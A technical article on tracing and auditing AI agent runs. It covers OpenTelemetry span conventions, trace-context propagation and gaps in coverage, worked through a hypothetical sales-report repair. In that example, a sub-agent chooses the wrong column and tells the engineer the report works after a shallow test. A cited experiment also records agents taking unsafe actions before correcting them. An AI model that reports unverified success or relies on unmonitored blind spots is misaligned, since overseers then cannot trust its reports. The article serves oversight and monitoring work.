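# Observability for AI agents: tracing decisions, permissions, actions and outcomes on short-lived infrastructure

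## What does it mean to see an AI agent's full execution path?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses what to do next and ordinary software carries out the choice. Observability means recording what an agent does in enough detail that a person can later reconstruct what the user asked for, what the model chose, which tools the agent used and on whose authority, what changed as a result, and whether that was what the user wanted. Most of the methods and vocabulary come from monitoring large web services.

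### Observability in control theory and in software

The word "observability" is older still. It comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, and IEEE, the engineers' professional society, credits the concept to Rudolf Kalman in 1960. A controller usually has only a few sensors and must infer the rest of the machine's state from their readings. In the simplest case, the state is a list of *n* numbers, the vector *x*, which changes according to *dx/dt = Ax*, and the sensors deliver *y = Cx*, where *A* and *C* are fixed matrices. The system is observable if any two different starting states lead to different sensor readings over time, because the readings are then enough to work out the state. This linear system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking *C*, *CA*, *CA²*, …, *CAⁿ⁻¹* has rank *n*.

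The state of a trolley rolling along a straight track at constant speed consists of its position and speed. A position sensor is enough to determine both, since two readings give the speed, but a speed sensor alone can't determine position because two trolleys that start at different points and roll equally fast always produce identical readings. Gilbert (1963) made the general point that an unobservable system has behaviour that no measurement of its available outputs can reveal. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable (which inputs can steer).

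Software engineers borrowed the term and use it more loosely. In their sense, observability is how well someone can work out what happened inside a program from its *telemetry*, the data a running system emits about itself. A web shop has no equations that describe it, so its observability is a matter of degree. Unlike Kalman's controller, engineers can usually add missing outputs by writing *instrumentation*, code or probes that produce telemetry. The older criterion is still a useful test of any record. If two runs could differ in some important way and still leave the same data, the record can't show which one happened, however large it is.

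The three main forms of telemetry are logs, metrics and traces. A log is a series of timestamped entries, each about one event. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as requests per second or money spent on model calls. A trace links the timed operations that belong to a single request. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and repair agent systems, illustrates the difference with a refund service made up of several agents. One agent passes on its verdict with a field named "reason", but the next stage needs a "refund reason code". About a third of a second later, a second agent logs an error because the refund interface has rejected its request. A count of errors points to the second agent, which did nothing wrong. Because both agents' log entries carry the same trace identifier, an engineer can work back from the rejected request to the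 malformed verdict.

### The agent loop, and the machines it runs on

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, assembles a text that contains the instruction, descriptions of the available tools and whatever has happened so far. The model reads it and writes either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments. The model cannot open a file or query a database by itself, so the harness (or a server it contacts) runs the tool. The harness then adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a common variant, ReAct, in which the model writes out a thought before each action. The survey also describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to reach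 tools and data, which spares developers from writing a separate connection for every pairing of model and tool. An agent can start further agents to do parts of the work. An *agent run* here means everything an agent does in answer to one instruction, including the work of its sub-agents.

The same survey represents a run as a trajectory of alternating states and actions, *σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ)*. Let *f(σ)* be 1 if the run completed its task and 0 if it failed. Step *i* is the faulty one if *f(σ) = 0* and replacing the action *aᵢ* with a sound one would have changed the result to 1. This definition comes from earlier work on locating failures, and applying it requires the complete list of steps and a verdict on the whole run. Wang, Li and their co-authors find it too narrow because a run can appear to complete its task and still contain a false answer.

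Many agent runs take place on *ephemeral infrastructure*, computing environments that a platform creates for one task and then deletes. Examples include containers (isolated packages of a program and its files), serverless functions (which a cloud provider starts on demand), and sandboxes (environments where code can run without reaching the rest of the machine). Each run starts clean, nobody pays for idle machines, and the isolation helps contain mistakes. But the files the agent wrote and the logs on the local disk disappear with the environment unless something has copied them out first, while any changes the agent made elsewhere remain.

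### From Dapper to agent traces

Distributed tracing in its present form goes back to Dapper, a system at Google. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) reports on more than two years of running it in production and acknowledges three earlier tracers, Pinpoint, Magpie and X-Trace. Google needed Dapper because a single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each with its own team. An engineer who saw a slow response could not tell which service was at fault, and might not know which services had taken part.

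Dapper gives each request a trace identifier and records each unit of work done for it as a *span*, with a name, start and end times, its own identifier and its parent's. In the Dapper paper's example, a request reaches a front-end server A, which calls B and C, and C has to call D and E before it can reply. The machines record their spans separately, but every span except the first, the root, points to its parent, so software can later assemble them into a tree.

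This works only if the identifiers are passed along with the work, which engineers call *context propagation*. Dapper attached them to the thread handling the request, copied them into any code set to run later, and sent them with each call between programs. Nearly all of the code for this was in a few libraries that Google's programs already shared, so most application programmers didn't have to change their code. An alternative, which Sigelman and colleagues call black-box monitoring, leaves the programs unchanged and uses statistics to infer which messages belong together. It is more portable but needs more data to be accurate.

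Some of Dapper's limits matter more for agents than they did for web search. Google wanted Dapper to run everywhere because even small unmonitored parts could undermine its usefulness, but it could not measure Dapper's exact coverage, since a process that emits no trace information is invisible to the tracer. It estimated that nearly every production process supported tracing, though 40 C++ programs and 33 Java programs, out of thousands, needed some manual work. Dapper also stored the names of calls but not their contents, to protect private data. Names are enough for an engineer looking for a delay, but an agent's harmless database query and a ruinous one may have the same name and differ only in their contents.

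*AgentOps* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2024) applies the tree of spans to agents. The paper surveys tools, found through GitHub and Google, that monitor agents or applications built on language models. All of them offered tracing (the text counts 17 tools, but the table lists 16). The paper also sets out a taxonomy of what a trace should hold, with nine types of span: agent, reasoning, planning, workflow, task, tool, evaluation, guardrail and LLM. A reasoning span holds the context, the knowledge the agent retrieved and the conclusion it reached. A tool span holds the tool's name, version and settings. Any span can also carry inputs and outputs, which Dapper left out.

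The taxonomy was a proposal, with testing in real cases left for future work. None of its nine span types is for the permission that a tool call used. A trace begins when the user submits a request and ends when the agent delivers its final result, so it doesn't cover anything the agent sets in motion for later.

### What changes when the model picks the path

In the systems that Dapper traced, programmers had fixed in advance which calls could follow which, so someone who knew the code could predict the rough shape of the tree. An agent's path takes shape during the run. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) lists what makes it vary: the model reasons probabilistically, the agent's memory grows as it works, tools can appear or vanish during the run, and agents hand tasks to one another at their own discretion. A language model assigns probabilities to possible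 continuations of a text, and the software usually draws from among them, so one early draw can lead two runs with identical instructions to make different sequences of tool calls. The paper states this variability as a general property of such systems and does not measure how often it occurs. A programmer who lacks a good record of a fault normally runs the program again and watches, but a second agent run may never come near the step that went wrong in the first.

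The other change is in how success is judged. Web monitoring treats a service as healthy if it returns status code 200 ("OK"). *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that such a code is no evidence that an agent acted correctly, and adds that faults surface late. An out-of-date memory entry read at step 3, for example, can show up as a failure at step 18. Wang and colleagues give two examples in their survey of agent operations. In the first, a patient tells a scheduling agent to keep the existing appointment until a new one is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, yet every tool call returns a success code. In the second, an agent that handles expense claims files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays the claim, and all the spans complete normally.

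The two cases fail for different reasons. In the appointment case, an ordinary trace already records the decisive fact, the order of the calls, but a reader can't judge that order without the patient's instruction. In the expense case, the calls are in the proper order, and the reader needs to see what the receipt says and how the agent classified it.

A run can also end in the correct state after going wrong along the way. The same survey includes a small experiment with 32 tasks, such as order processing and configuration changes, each repeated three times. In most of the 96 runs, the experimenters altered one decision so that the agent, for instance, picked the wrong order or skipped a policy check. When the agent could repair its work only after an evaluator had reported a failure at the end, 99 per cent of the runs finished in the correct state, but only 50 per cent avoided unsafe operations.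 If an agent changed the wrong customer's order and then restored it, the change had still happened, and an audit entry for it remained. Because the experimenters planted the faults, the percentages don't measure how often working agents behave like this, but they do show how much an observer can miss by checking only the final state.

### An example: the nightly sales report

A hypothetical case illustrates most of these difficulties. A company's automated nightly sales report fails because someone has reorganised the orders database. The next afternoon, an engineer asks an agent to repair the report, and a platform starts a sandbox for the run. The agent starts a sub-agent, which reads the database with the engineer's delegated access (*delegation* is a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent). The sub-agent finds that the database now has two sales columns instead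 of one, the first showing sales before refunds and the second showing sales after refunds. It picks the first. It edits the report script in the company's code repository, runs the script once without an error, and schedules a job for two in the morning. The agent tells the engineer that the report works again, and the platform deletes the sandbox. At two o'clock, the job runs and sends the sales department totals that are too high because they include refunded sales.

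One morning, someone notices that the totals are wrong. Every tool call succeeded, the sandbox no longer exists, and nobody there wrote the faulty line of code. To explain the error, a person has to follow seven links from the request to the totals.

| Link | Question | Component able to record it | What nobody can know without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and context | What did the engineer ask for, and what else did the model have in its text when it chose? | The harness, which assembles that text | Whether the error began with a vague request, an outdated description of the database, or neither |
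| Model decision | What did the model choose, and what reason did it write down? | The harness, or the service that runs the model | Whether the sub-agent weighed the two columns against each other or gave the second no attention |
| Tool call | Which tool did the model request, with which arguments, and what came back? | The harness, or a *gateway*, a component through which tool calls pass on their way to the tools | Which query, which edit and which schedule the agent asked for |
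| Permission used | On whose authority did the call go through, and what did that authority cover? | The service that issues credentials, the gateway, or the access check in the database | Whether the sub-agent acted for the engineer or under an account of its own, and whether the grant extended to scheduling jobs |
| Action in the target system | What did the database, the repository and the scheduler do? | The audit logs of those systems | Whether they did what the call asked, or something more or less |
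| Later effect | What happened afterwards because of that action? | The scheduler, and the machine that runs the job | Whether the two o'clock job came from this run or from somebody else's work |
| Outcome | Did the engineer get a correct report? | A person, or a check against the company's accounts | Whether the run did any good at all |

The tool call and the action in the target system should have separate rows because a tool call is only a request. The sub-agent requests an edit, and the repository's history shows which lines changed. The two usually match, but they can differ when a tool fails halfway or does more than described. In those cases, a trace that stops at the call is wrong about what changed.

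The record of an action can easily omit the permission behind it. If the sub-agent logs in with the engineer's own credentials, the database may write the same entry as if the engineer had typed the query by hand. Later analysis can't tell identical entries apart, so some component has to record the permission when the sub-agent uses it.

The job starts at two in the morning with no parent request, so in Dapper's terms it is the root span of a new trace. Nothing connects it to the trace from the previous afternoon unless someone stored that trace's identifier with the job. Under the 2024 taxonomy, the agent's trace closed when the agent announced that the report worked.

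Telemetry does not contain the outcome, because someone has to know what the correct total was. On the afternoon of the repair, *f(σ)* was 1 by the only test the sub-agent ran, which was whether the script finished. By the next morning it was 0. The formal definition of a faulty step then identifies the choice of column, as it should. It may equally identify the test, since a comparison with last week's totals would probably have exposed the error and led the sub-agent to correct it. A complete record narrows the search for a cause, but not always to a single step.

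### Three tests of a full record

No component in the table can record all seven links. The harness has the first three, the company's other systems hold the middle links, and the last may exist only in an accountant's spreadsheet. A record of the full path therefore has to contain every link, connect the links to each other, and give its reader grounds to trust it.

On the first test, the best overview of current methods is *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies published since 2024. It found that logging methods commonly record inputs, outputs, timings and the context of each operation. Fewer record the model's reasoning or the permissions behind an action, and coverage of exchanges between agents is patchy. According to the survey, this is because the running software produces the common items directly, whereas someone must deliberately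 expose the reasoning and attach the permission. By the survey's definition, a log entry showing that the sub-agent queried the orders table counts as permission information only if it also shows the grant that allowed the query.

Most of these methods run inside the agent's own framework. A smaller group monitors from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system. These methods can catch activity that the framework misses, but they make it harder to tell which agent or task the activity belongs to. Only a few methods combine the two approaches. *ExecWeave* (2026) describes commercial products similarly, saying that they concentrate on the behaviour of applications that developers have instrumented. In the sales-report case, this focus favours the top three rows of the table and neglects the rest. The survey covers published research, so it is a better guide to what people have built and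 described than to what companies run.

The *coverage* of a record is the share of an agent's actions that pass through a point where some component records them. It is hard to measure because missing actions leave nothing to count, a problem Google's engineers encountered in 2010.

The second test can fail even when the first succeeds. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents, each of which logs its model calls and tool calls separately using OpenTelemetry, the open standard for telemetry. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. The paper notes that passing the trace context from agent to agent would let the engineer follow the request directly. In the sales-report case, the harness, the database, the repository and the scheduler could each have a flawless log, and the person at breakfast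 would still have to guess which entries belonged together from their times. The guess would probably be right if only one agent had been working that afternoon, but it would be unreliable if there had been forty.

The kind of connection a join records also matters. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing a run as a graph whose nodes are pieces of information and operations, and whose edges each have a stated type. It distinguishes influence from support, because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The list of columns influenced the sub-agent's edit, but nothing in the list supported reading "sales" as sales before refunds. If a record links the two without stating the type of connection, a reader may assume that the list justified the edit.

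Wang, Zhang and their co-authors found that none of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in their catalogue evaluates the whole chain from end to end, so it is hard to say how well current systems connect it. They collected 71 works by following citations from fifteen starting points, and they warn that work missing from their tables may still exist.

Trust, the third test, depends on how an entry came about and what protects it from later change, which Wang and colleagues treat as separate attributes of a record in the same survey of traces. Few of the systems they reviewed describe traces that would reveal tampering. An entry's origin matters even when nobody has tampered with it, because some methods fill gaps by inference. Watson, which the log-analysis survey by Wang and colleagues discusses, reconstructs plausible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs when the agent left none. That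 may help a reader, provided the entry is marked as a reconstruction.

An agent's own statements need similar care. The message that the sales report worked again belongs in the record, but it came from the same fallible process that chose the wrong column, whereas the scheduler logged the two o'clock job without the model's help. Missing entries are harder to interpret. If the scheduler's log shows only that one job, the sub-agent may have scheduled nothing else, or a second entry may have been lost. Unless the reader can tell these cases apart, the log cannot show that the two o'clock job was the only one.

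## How are model calls and tool calls traced?

The harness handles the instruction, the model's decision and the tool call, so it can record all three as they occur. Developers usually have it use OpenTelemetry's format. OpenTelemetry includes libraries that create spans, a protocol (OTLP) that sends them to a *backend* for storage and search, and *semantic conventions* that standardize the names of the fields in a span. Shared names matter because a company may run agents built on several frameworks. If one framework recorded the model's name under "model" and another under "engine", a search using only one of those names would miss some calls to that model.

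The earlier conventions for web and database traffic have no fields for data such as token counts (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and providers charge by), so OpenTelemetry formed a working group for generative AI in April 2024. According to Greptime (2026), the group began with model calls and later added agents, MCP tool calls, content capture and answer evaluation.

### Spans for agents, models and tools

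OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span called `invoke_agent`, which lasts from a request to an agent until the agent answers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span, usually called `chat`, for a single call to a model. The `execute_tool` span covers a tool call, and requests sent over MCP have their own span.

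| Span name | What it times | Kind | Attributes most useful for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` + agent's name | One call to an agent | CLIENT or INTERNAL | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier |
| `chat` + model's name | One call to a model | Usually CLIENT | Model requested, model that answered, settings, tokens in and out, reason the model stopped |
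| `execute_tool` + tool's name | The running of one tool | INTERNAL | Tool's name and type, identifier of the call, type of error |
| `tools/call` + tool's name | One MCP request to run a tool | CLIENT at the sender, SERVER at the receiver | MCP method, session identifier, request identifier |

A span's *kind* marks which side of an exchange it describes. A CLIENT span times a request to another process from the sender's side, a SERVER span times the receiver's handling of that request, and an INTERNAL span times work inside one process. An agent built with LangChain or CrewAI normally runs in the caller's process and gets an INTERNAL span, while a call to an agent hosted on AWS Bedrock gets a CLIENT span. Span kinds help a reader find gaps, because a CLIENT span with no child spans usually means that the work continued in a program that sent no telemetry to this trace.

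The conventions require few attributes. Agent and model spans must always include the operation's name and the provider's name. They must include some others, such as the conversation identifier, only when the instrumentation has them, and token counts are recommended but not required. Recording the model's input and output text is opt-in because that text often contains personal data. Two traces can therefore follow the conventions and still differ greatly in what a reader can learn from them.

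The recorded provider name can also be wrong, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format. Instrumentation that recognizes the format may record "openai" even when another company's model answered. The conventions allow for this and suggest checking the server's address and the model name in the response. The response can identify the model more exactly than the request does. In the official examples, the request specifies `gpt-4` and the response lists `gpt-4-0613`. An engineer who wants to know months later which model chose the wrong sales column needs the longer name.

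A tool's span and the span of the model call that requested it sit side by side under the agent's span, because the model call has already ended when the harness runs the tool. Each request has a call identifier, which appears in the model's output and which the harness can copy onto the tool's span. A reader can use the identifier to match the two spans only if the trace includes the model's output, which is part of the opt-in text. Otherwise, the reader must infer from the order of the spans which model call led to which tool, which is harder when an agent has several calls open at once.

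In spring 2026, the documentation listed eight operations, including creating an agent and retrieving documents, but none for a workflow, a sequence of steps that a programmer fixes in advance. Later drafts add an `invoke_workflow` span that encloses the participating agents, so a reader can distinguish the order the programmer set from the order a model chose.

MCP has its own conventions because an MCP tool runs in a separate program, the MCP server. Each message from the harness to the server names a method, such as `tools/list` to list the available tools or `tools/call` to run one. Instrumentation could easily record the same call twice in the harness, once as a tool and once as an MCP request. To avoid this, the conventions say that the MCP library should add its attributes to the tool's span if one is already open. The server then opens a SERVER span for its own work.

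### The database step of the sales report

If every program in the sales-report case followed these conventions and the sub-agent reached the orders database through an MCP server, the database step would produce the tree below. Span identifiers are shortened to four characters.

```
span                                   kind      id    parent
invoke_agent report-repair             INTERNAL  91b0  none
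├─ chat model-a                        CLIENT    c27d  91b0
└─ execute_tool start_subagent         INTERNAL  05fe  91b0
   └─ invoke_agent database-reader     INTERNAL  e814  05fe
      ├─ chat model-a                  CLIENT    6a3c  e814
      ├─ execute_tool run_query        INTERNAL  3fa9  e814
      │  └─ tools/call run_query       SERVER    b7d2  3fa9
      │     └─ SELECT orders           CLIENT    48ce  b7d2
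      └─ chat model-a                  CLIENT    f035  e814
```

The first agent calls the model (c27d), which returns a request for a sub-agent. The harness treats starting a sub-agent as a tool call, so all the sub-agent's work is recorded under 05fe. The sub-agent's first model call (6a3c) returns a request for a few rows of the orders table. The harness runs the tool (3fa9), the MCP server receives the request (b7d2), and the server's database library sends the query (48ce). The harness then adds the rows to the model's input and calls the model again (f035). The edit, the test and the scheduling of the job would follow as further children of e814.

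The sub-agent picks the wrong column in span f035. If the harness recorded only the required and recommended attributes, that span contains a model name, a duration, token counts and a stop reason. A jump in input tokens between 6a3c and f035 would suggest that the rows reached the model. But a run that picked the other column could leave exactly the same data, so the choice is unobservable by the test from control theory. An engineer would have to turn on message recording before the run to see it.

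### How the identifier travels

Two programs, the harness and the MCP server, wrote the spans in that tree. The server could attach b7d2 to 3fa9 only because the harness had sent it the right identifiers. Trace Context, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a short line of text for this purpose, called `traceparent`:

```
00-7c1e5a90d2f84b3695ab40cc18e7f26d-3fa92c4e107bd865-01
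```

Hyphens separate four hexadecimal fields. The first, `00`, is the format version. The next 32 characters identify the trace, and the 16 after them identify the sender's current span, which here is the tool span shortened to 3fa9 in this report. The last two characters hold flags, one of which records whether the sender chose to keep this trace. A companion line, `tracestate`, can carry extra vendor-specific data.

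The receiver keeps the trace identifier, generates a new identifier for its own span and records the sender's span identifier as that span's parent. If it calls another program, it forwards the line with the same trace identifier and its own span identifier in the third field. No central service assigns the identifiers. A trace identifier has 128 bits, so if programs choose them at random, the chance that any two of *n* traces share one is roughly *n²/2¹²⁹*, which is less than one in 10²⁰ for a billion traces.

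The line travels as a header in HTTP requests. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, adds the header to its calls to model providers when the connection accepts custom headers. The provider decides whether its own work appears in the trace.

MCP messages often have no HTTP header to travel in, since a harness may talk to a local MCP server through a pipe between two processes. OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions put the line inside the message instead, in a field called `_meta`:

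```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "run_query",
   "arguments": {"sql": "SELECT * FROM orders LIMIT 5"},
   "_meta": {"traceparent":
     "00-7c1e5a90d2f84b3695ab40cc18e7f26d-3fa92c4e107bd865-01"}}}
```

This works over any connection and ties the context to one message even when many share the connection. Similarly, when a program sends a message through a queue, it stores `traceparent` in the message's properties. The program that takes the message off the queue minutes or hours later can read it there.

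A program can pass trace context to a child process (a program it starts) in environment variables, which are named values the new process receives at startup. Anthropic describes this for its Agent SDK, a library for building agents on the program behind Claude Code, its coding agent. The SDK starts that program as a child process. If the application has a span open, the SDK sets `TRACEPARENT` and `TRACESTATE`, and the agent's first span becomes a child of the application's span. With propagation switched on, the agent also passes `TRACEPARENT` to every Bash or PowerShell command it runs, so any spans the command produces join the same trace. This method suits processes that do one job. A worker that stayed alive for days would keep the variable from the request that started it and, unless it received newer context another way, would record all its later work under that request.

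The simplest case for agents is a sub-agent in the same program. In Anthropic's SDK, its spans nest under the tool span that started it, much as in the tree above. Agents that exchange messages as equals need a more explicit link. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that records each message twice, as an `a2a_send` span at the sender and an `a2a_receive` span at the receiver. The sender can put the trace context in the message, and the receiver restores it.

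Both message spans identify the two agents and the message, and include a short preview of the text and its SHA-256 hash, a value that changes if even one character of the text changes. A reader can compare the two hashes to check that the message arrived as sent, without access to its full text. In the refund example, the hashes would match because the first agent misnamed the field when it wrote the message.

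### When a link replaces a parent

A span can have only one parent. This is awkward when an agent summarizes the answers of three sub-agents, or when a program handles twenty messages from a queue together. OpenTelemetry therefore has *span links*. A link stores the trace and span identifiers of another span, which may belong to a different trace, and a span can have any number of links. For queues, its conventions recommend a link by default and allow a parent as well when one message leads to one piece of work.

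Links also suit work that starts long after its cause. When the sub-agent schedules the two o'clock job, the scheduler could save the `traceparent` line with it. The job can then start its own trace, with a link back to the span of the tool call that scheduled it. If the job used that span as its parent instead, the afternoon's trace would stay open for half a day, and most of its duration would be waiting.

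When a request arrives from outside, a company may also prefer to start a new trace and keep the outside identifiers as a link, so that outsiders can't choose which of its traces the request joins.

The later span stores the link, so an investigator who starts from the wrong totals can follow it back to the repair. But finding what resulted from the repair requires a backend that can search links in the opposite direction.

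### What one missing hand-over does

Suppose the MCP server runs an old library that ignores `_meta`. It receives the request for `run_query` and finds no `traceparent`, so it draws a new trace identifier and starts a root span. The database library then joins the server's new trace. Every program has followed its instructions, nothing reports an error, and the backend now holds two unrelated traces:

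```
trace 7c1e…
invoke_agent report-repair
├─ chat model-a
└─ execute_tool start_subagent
   └─ invoke_agent database-reader
      ├─ chat model-a
      ├─ execute_tool run_query
      └─ chat model-a

trace d94a…
tools/call run_query
└─ SELECT orders
```

The upper trace looks complete because many tools don't call other services, and the lower one looks like a request with no caller. An engineer can try to match them by time. If forty agents use the server and each sends a query every thirty seconds on average, the other thirty-nine will start about half a query, on average, during a tool span of 0.4 seconds. If their queries arrive at random, at least one will start within that span about 40 per cent of the time, leaving the engineer with more than one possible match. The MCP session and request identifiers would show which query is the right one, but only if both programs recorded them.

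Such breaks occur in current products. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions of Claude Code ignore an incoming `TRACEPARENT` and always start a new trace. In versions before 2.1.212, log entries that Claude Code wrote outside an active span had no trace identifier. LangChain's tracing of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agents, has a larger gap. Sub-agents report through a separate event stream that LangChain does not yet read, so its traces contain only the top-level session. In the sales-report case, the trace would omit the whole database step.

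Grouping traces by conversation or session can partly make up for this. Many tools attach a conversation or session identifier to every span, so a search finds all the traces from one conversation. Honeycomb (2026), a backend vendor, announced a view that shows the work of several agents across several traces on one timeline. This kind of grouping shows the order of events but not which caused which, and it leaves out any program, like the old MCP server, that also never received the session identifier.

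### Are the conventions stable?

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are probably still in development. The latest dated account of their status, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), reports that they had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August 2026. Wang writes for the software company TrueFoundry.

The official documentation from spring 2026 already marked the generative AI attributes "Development", while general attributes such as the server's address were "Stable". In May 2026, a public index listed a new repository for the generative AI, MCP and provider-specific conventions, which OpenTelemetry describes there as an extension of the main conventions. Wang says the conventions moved to the new repository in June. The old documentation is now a short notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, that directs readers there.

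Business Tech Navigator, a trade site, reported in June 2026 that the working group had released a stable specification in this repository. Wang found no release there two months later, so the report was almost certainly wrong. OpenObserve, a vendor, describes some core model-call attributes as stable or nearly stable, but the official tables don't support that. A first release between September and December is possible, but none of these accounts is evidence of one.

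"Development" status means that names may still change. If one does, a saved search for the old name will return fewer results without warning. Under OpenTelemetry's transition plan, existing instrumentation should keep using the names from version 1.36.0 or earlier by default, and switch to the newest ones only when a user sets an environment variable. This protects existing dashboards, but it also means that two agents in one company can follow different versions of the conventions, so an investigator has to search for both sets of names.

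### Who produces these traces

Large providers are using the generative AI conventions even though they are still unsettled. In October, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta that exports traces from Managed Agents, from its interface for direct model calls, and from its SDKs. Each agent turn, model call and tool use is exported as a span with its timing, tokens and identifiers, using names that follow the conventions. Customers must first enter a destination in Anthropic's console for Managed Agents and direct model calls, while the SDKs export by themselves. Anthropic named twelve tools that can receive the traces and said that any other tool with a standard OTLP address would work. In November, Daws's *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (2026) reported that Anthropic had added MLflow as a named destination.

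The harness for Managed Agents runs on Anthropic's machines, where customers can't add their own instrumentation, so the traces depend on what Anthropic chooses to report. OpenAI offers comparable traces for its hosted agent sessions, but builds them only after a turn has ended. Customers can download these as OTLP files to reconstruct what the agent did, but can't use them to watch the agent while it works.

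Cloudflare runs customers' programs, called Workers, on its own network. In its agent traces, the agent framework produces the `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` spans, and the platform adds spans for web requests and for queries to its D1 database. A query can therefore appear under an agent's turn even if the tool's author added no tracing code. Some frameworks produce the standard spans automatically, others need a wrapper around the library that calls the model, and developers who write their own harness have to create each span manually. Cloudflare warns that its traces are not a complete record of a conversation, partly because it may truncate long messages and results.

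Span names still differ from product to product, even within one company. Claude Code's tracing, which is also in beta, uses its own span names, according to Anthropic's guide to the Agent SDK.

| Step | OpenTelemetry, spring 2026 | Claude Agent SDK | Cloudflare | llmmas-otel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn of an agent | `invoke_agent` | `claude_code.interaction` | `invoke_agent` | `agent_step` |
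| Model call | `chat` | `claude_code.llm_request` | `chat` | `llm_call` |
| Tool call | `execute_tool` | `claude_code.tool` | `execute_tool` | a tool-call span |
| Wait for a person's approval | none | `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user` | `tool_approval` | none |
| Message between agents | none | none; sub-agents nest under a tool span | none; sub-agents nest under the operation that started them | `a2a_send`, `a2a_receive` |

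The approval row affects timing as well as naming. If a person takes four minutes to approve a database query, a trace with a single tool span makes the query itself appear to take four minutes. A separate span for the wait corrects this and shows that the tool call paused for a person's decision. According to Anthropic, traces from its add-in for Microsoft Office also include context compaction, a step the basic spans don't cover. During compaction, the harness shortens the earlier conversation to make room. Anyone investigating why an agent forgot an instruction would check the compaction step first.

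These pages show that the exports exist, but they contain little evidence on how well traces help people find faults, and most of the pages come from companies that sell the product. Seyedghorban and colleagues ran an experiment with llmmas-otel, giving thirty programming tasks to a small demonstration system and to ChatDev, in which several agents play the parts of a software team. Each task ran five times normally, five times with a one-second delay in the planning phase's first model call, and five times with the same delay in a message from the planning agent to the coding agent. In the demonstration system, the ratio of extra running time to delay was about 1.05 for the delayed model call and 1.30 for the delayed message. In ChatDev, the ratios averaged 48 and 59, and they conclude that a small delay can cascade through many later steps.

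The figures don't support that very firmly. ChatDev's medians were 14 and 7, so a few very slow runs account for much of the averages. The model's outputs also vary from run to run, which changes how many messages the agents exchange, and the paper doesn't report how much the running time varies without any delay. Even the demonstration system, where the planner simply hands over to the coder, slowed by 0.3 seconds more than the one-second pause should have added, probably because of ordinary variation. The experiment does show that Seyedghorban and colleagues could fit the tool to an existing system by marking a few points in its code. They did not test whether the traces were complete or whether they helped engineers find faults faster.

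### One span for a whole shell command

Work appears as a span only if a framework, an SDK, a platform or a programmer has instrumented it. The problem is worst for the shell, the tool that coding agents rely on most, because it runs any command the model writes. When the sub-agent in the sales-report case uses the shell to test the edited script, the trace records a single nine-second `execute_tool` span with no error. During that time, the script may read a million orders, write a spreadsheet and delete the previous one.

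Recording a tool call's arguments and result adds the command's text and output to the span. For a script, these may be just a file name and the word "done". Passing `TRACEPARENT` to the command helps only if the program it runs produces spans, and ordinary file tools such as `cp` and `rm` don't. A command can also start a second program in the background and return immediately, so the span closes while that program is still running.

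A gateway can add spans that don't depend on the harness. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes one that records every model call and MCP tool call passing through it, even from an uninstrumented script. If an agent has its own tracing, the gateway places its spans beneath the agent's. But a shell command inside the sandbox doesn't pass through the gateway, so recording the processes it starts and the files it touches requires monitoring in the operating system. Without that monitoring, the test run would leave the same span even if the script had also emailed its totals to the sales department.

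## Can the record show why the model chose an action?

In the sales-report case, the sub-agent picked the wrong column during its second model call. An engineer who asks why may want to know what text the model received, what it wrote, or what made it pick that column. The harness can save the input and output text but not the cause, because saying what caused the choice also means saying what the model would have done with a different input, and the run shows only what it did with the input it received.

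### What the harness has to save

Because the harness may drop or compact old messages, the conversation as the user saw it can differ from what the model read.

| What to save | What an investigator can't settle without it |
|---|---|
| The exact input, after any truncation or compaction | Whether the second sales column reached the model at all |
| The tool definitions: names, descriptions and argument formats | Whether a misleading description steered the model |
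| The exact model version | Whether a later test uses the same model |
| The settings, such as temperature, which controls how often the software draws less probable tokens | How much the choice could vary with the same input |
| The complete output, including tool calls | What the model asked for, and in what words |
| Any reasoning text that the provider releases | Which considerations the model wrote down before it chose |

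The list of settings can be long. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, a study of failed coding runs, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) fixed the numerical precision of the model's weights, the version of the program serving it, the maximum input length, the temperature and a second limit on random draws, and switched off the model's reasoning. A company that runs its own model can save all these settings, but a customer of a hosted model usually sees only a model name and a few settings.

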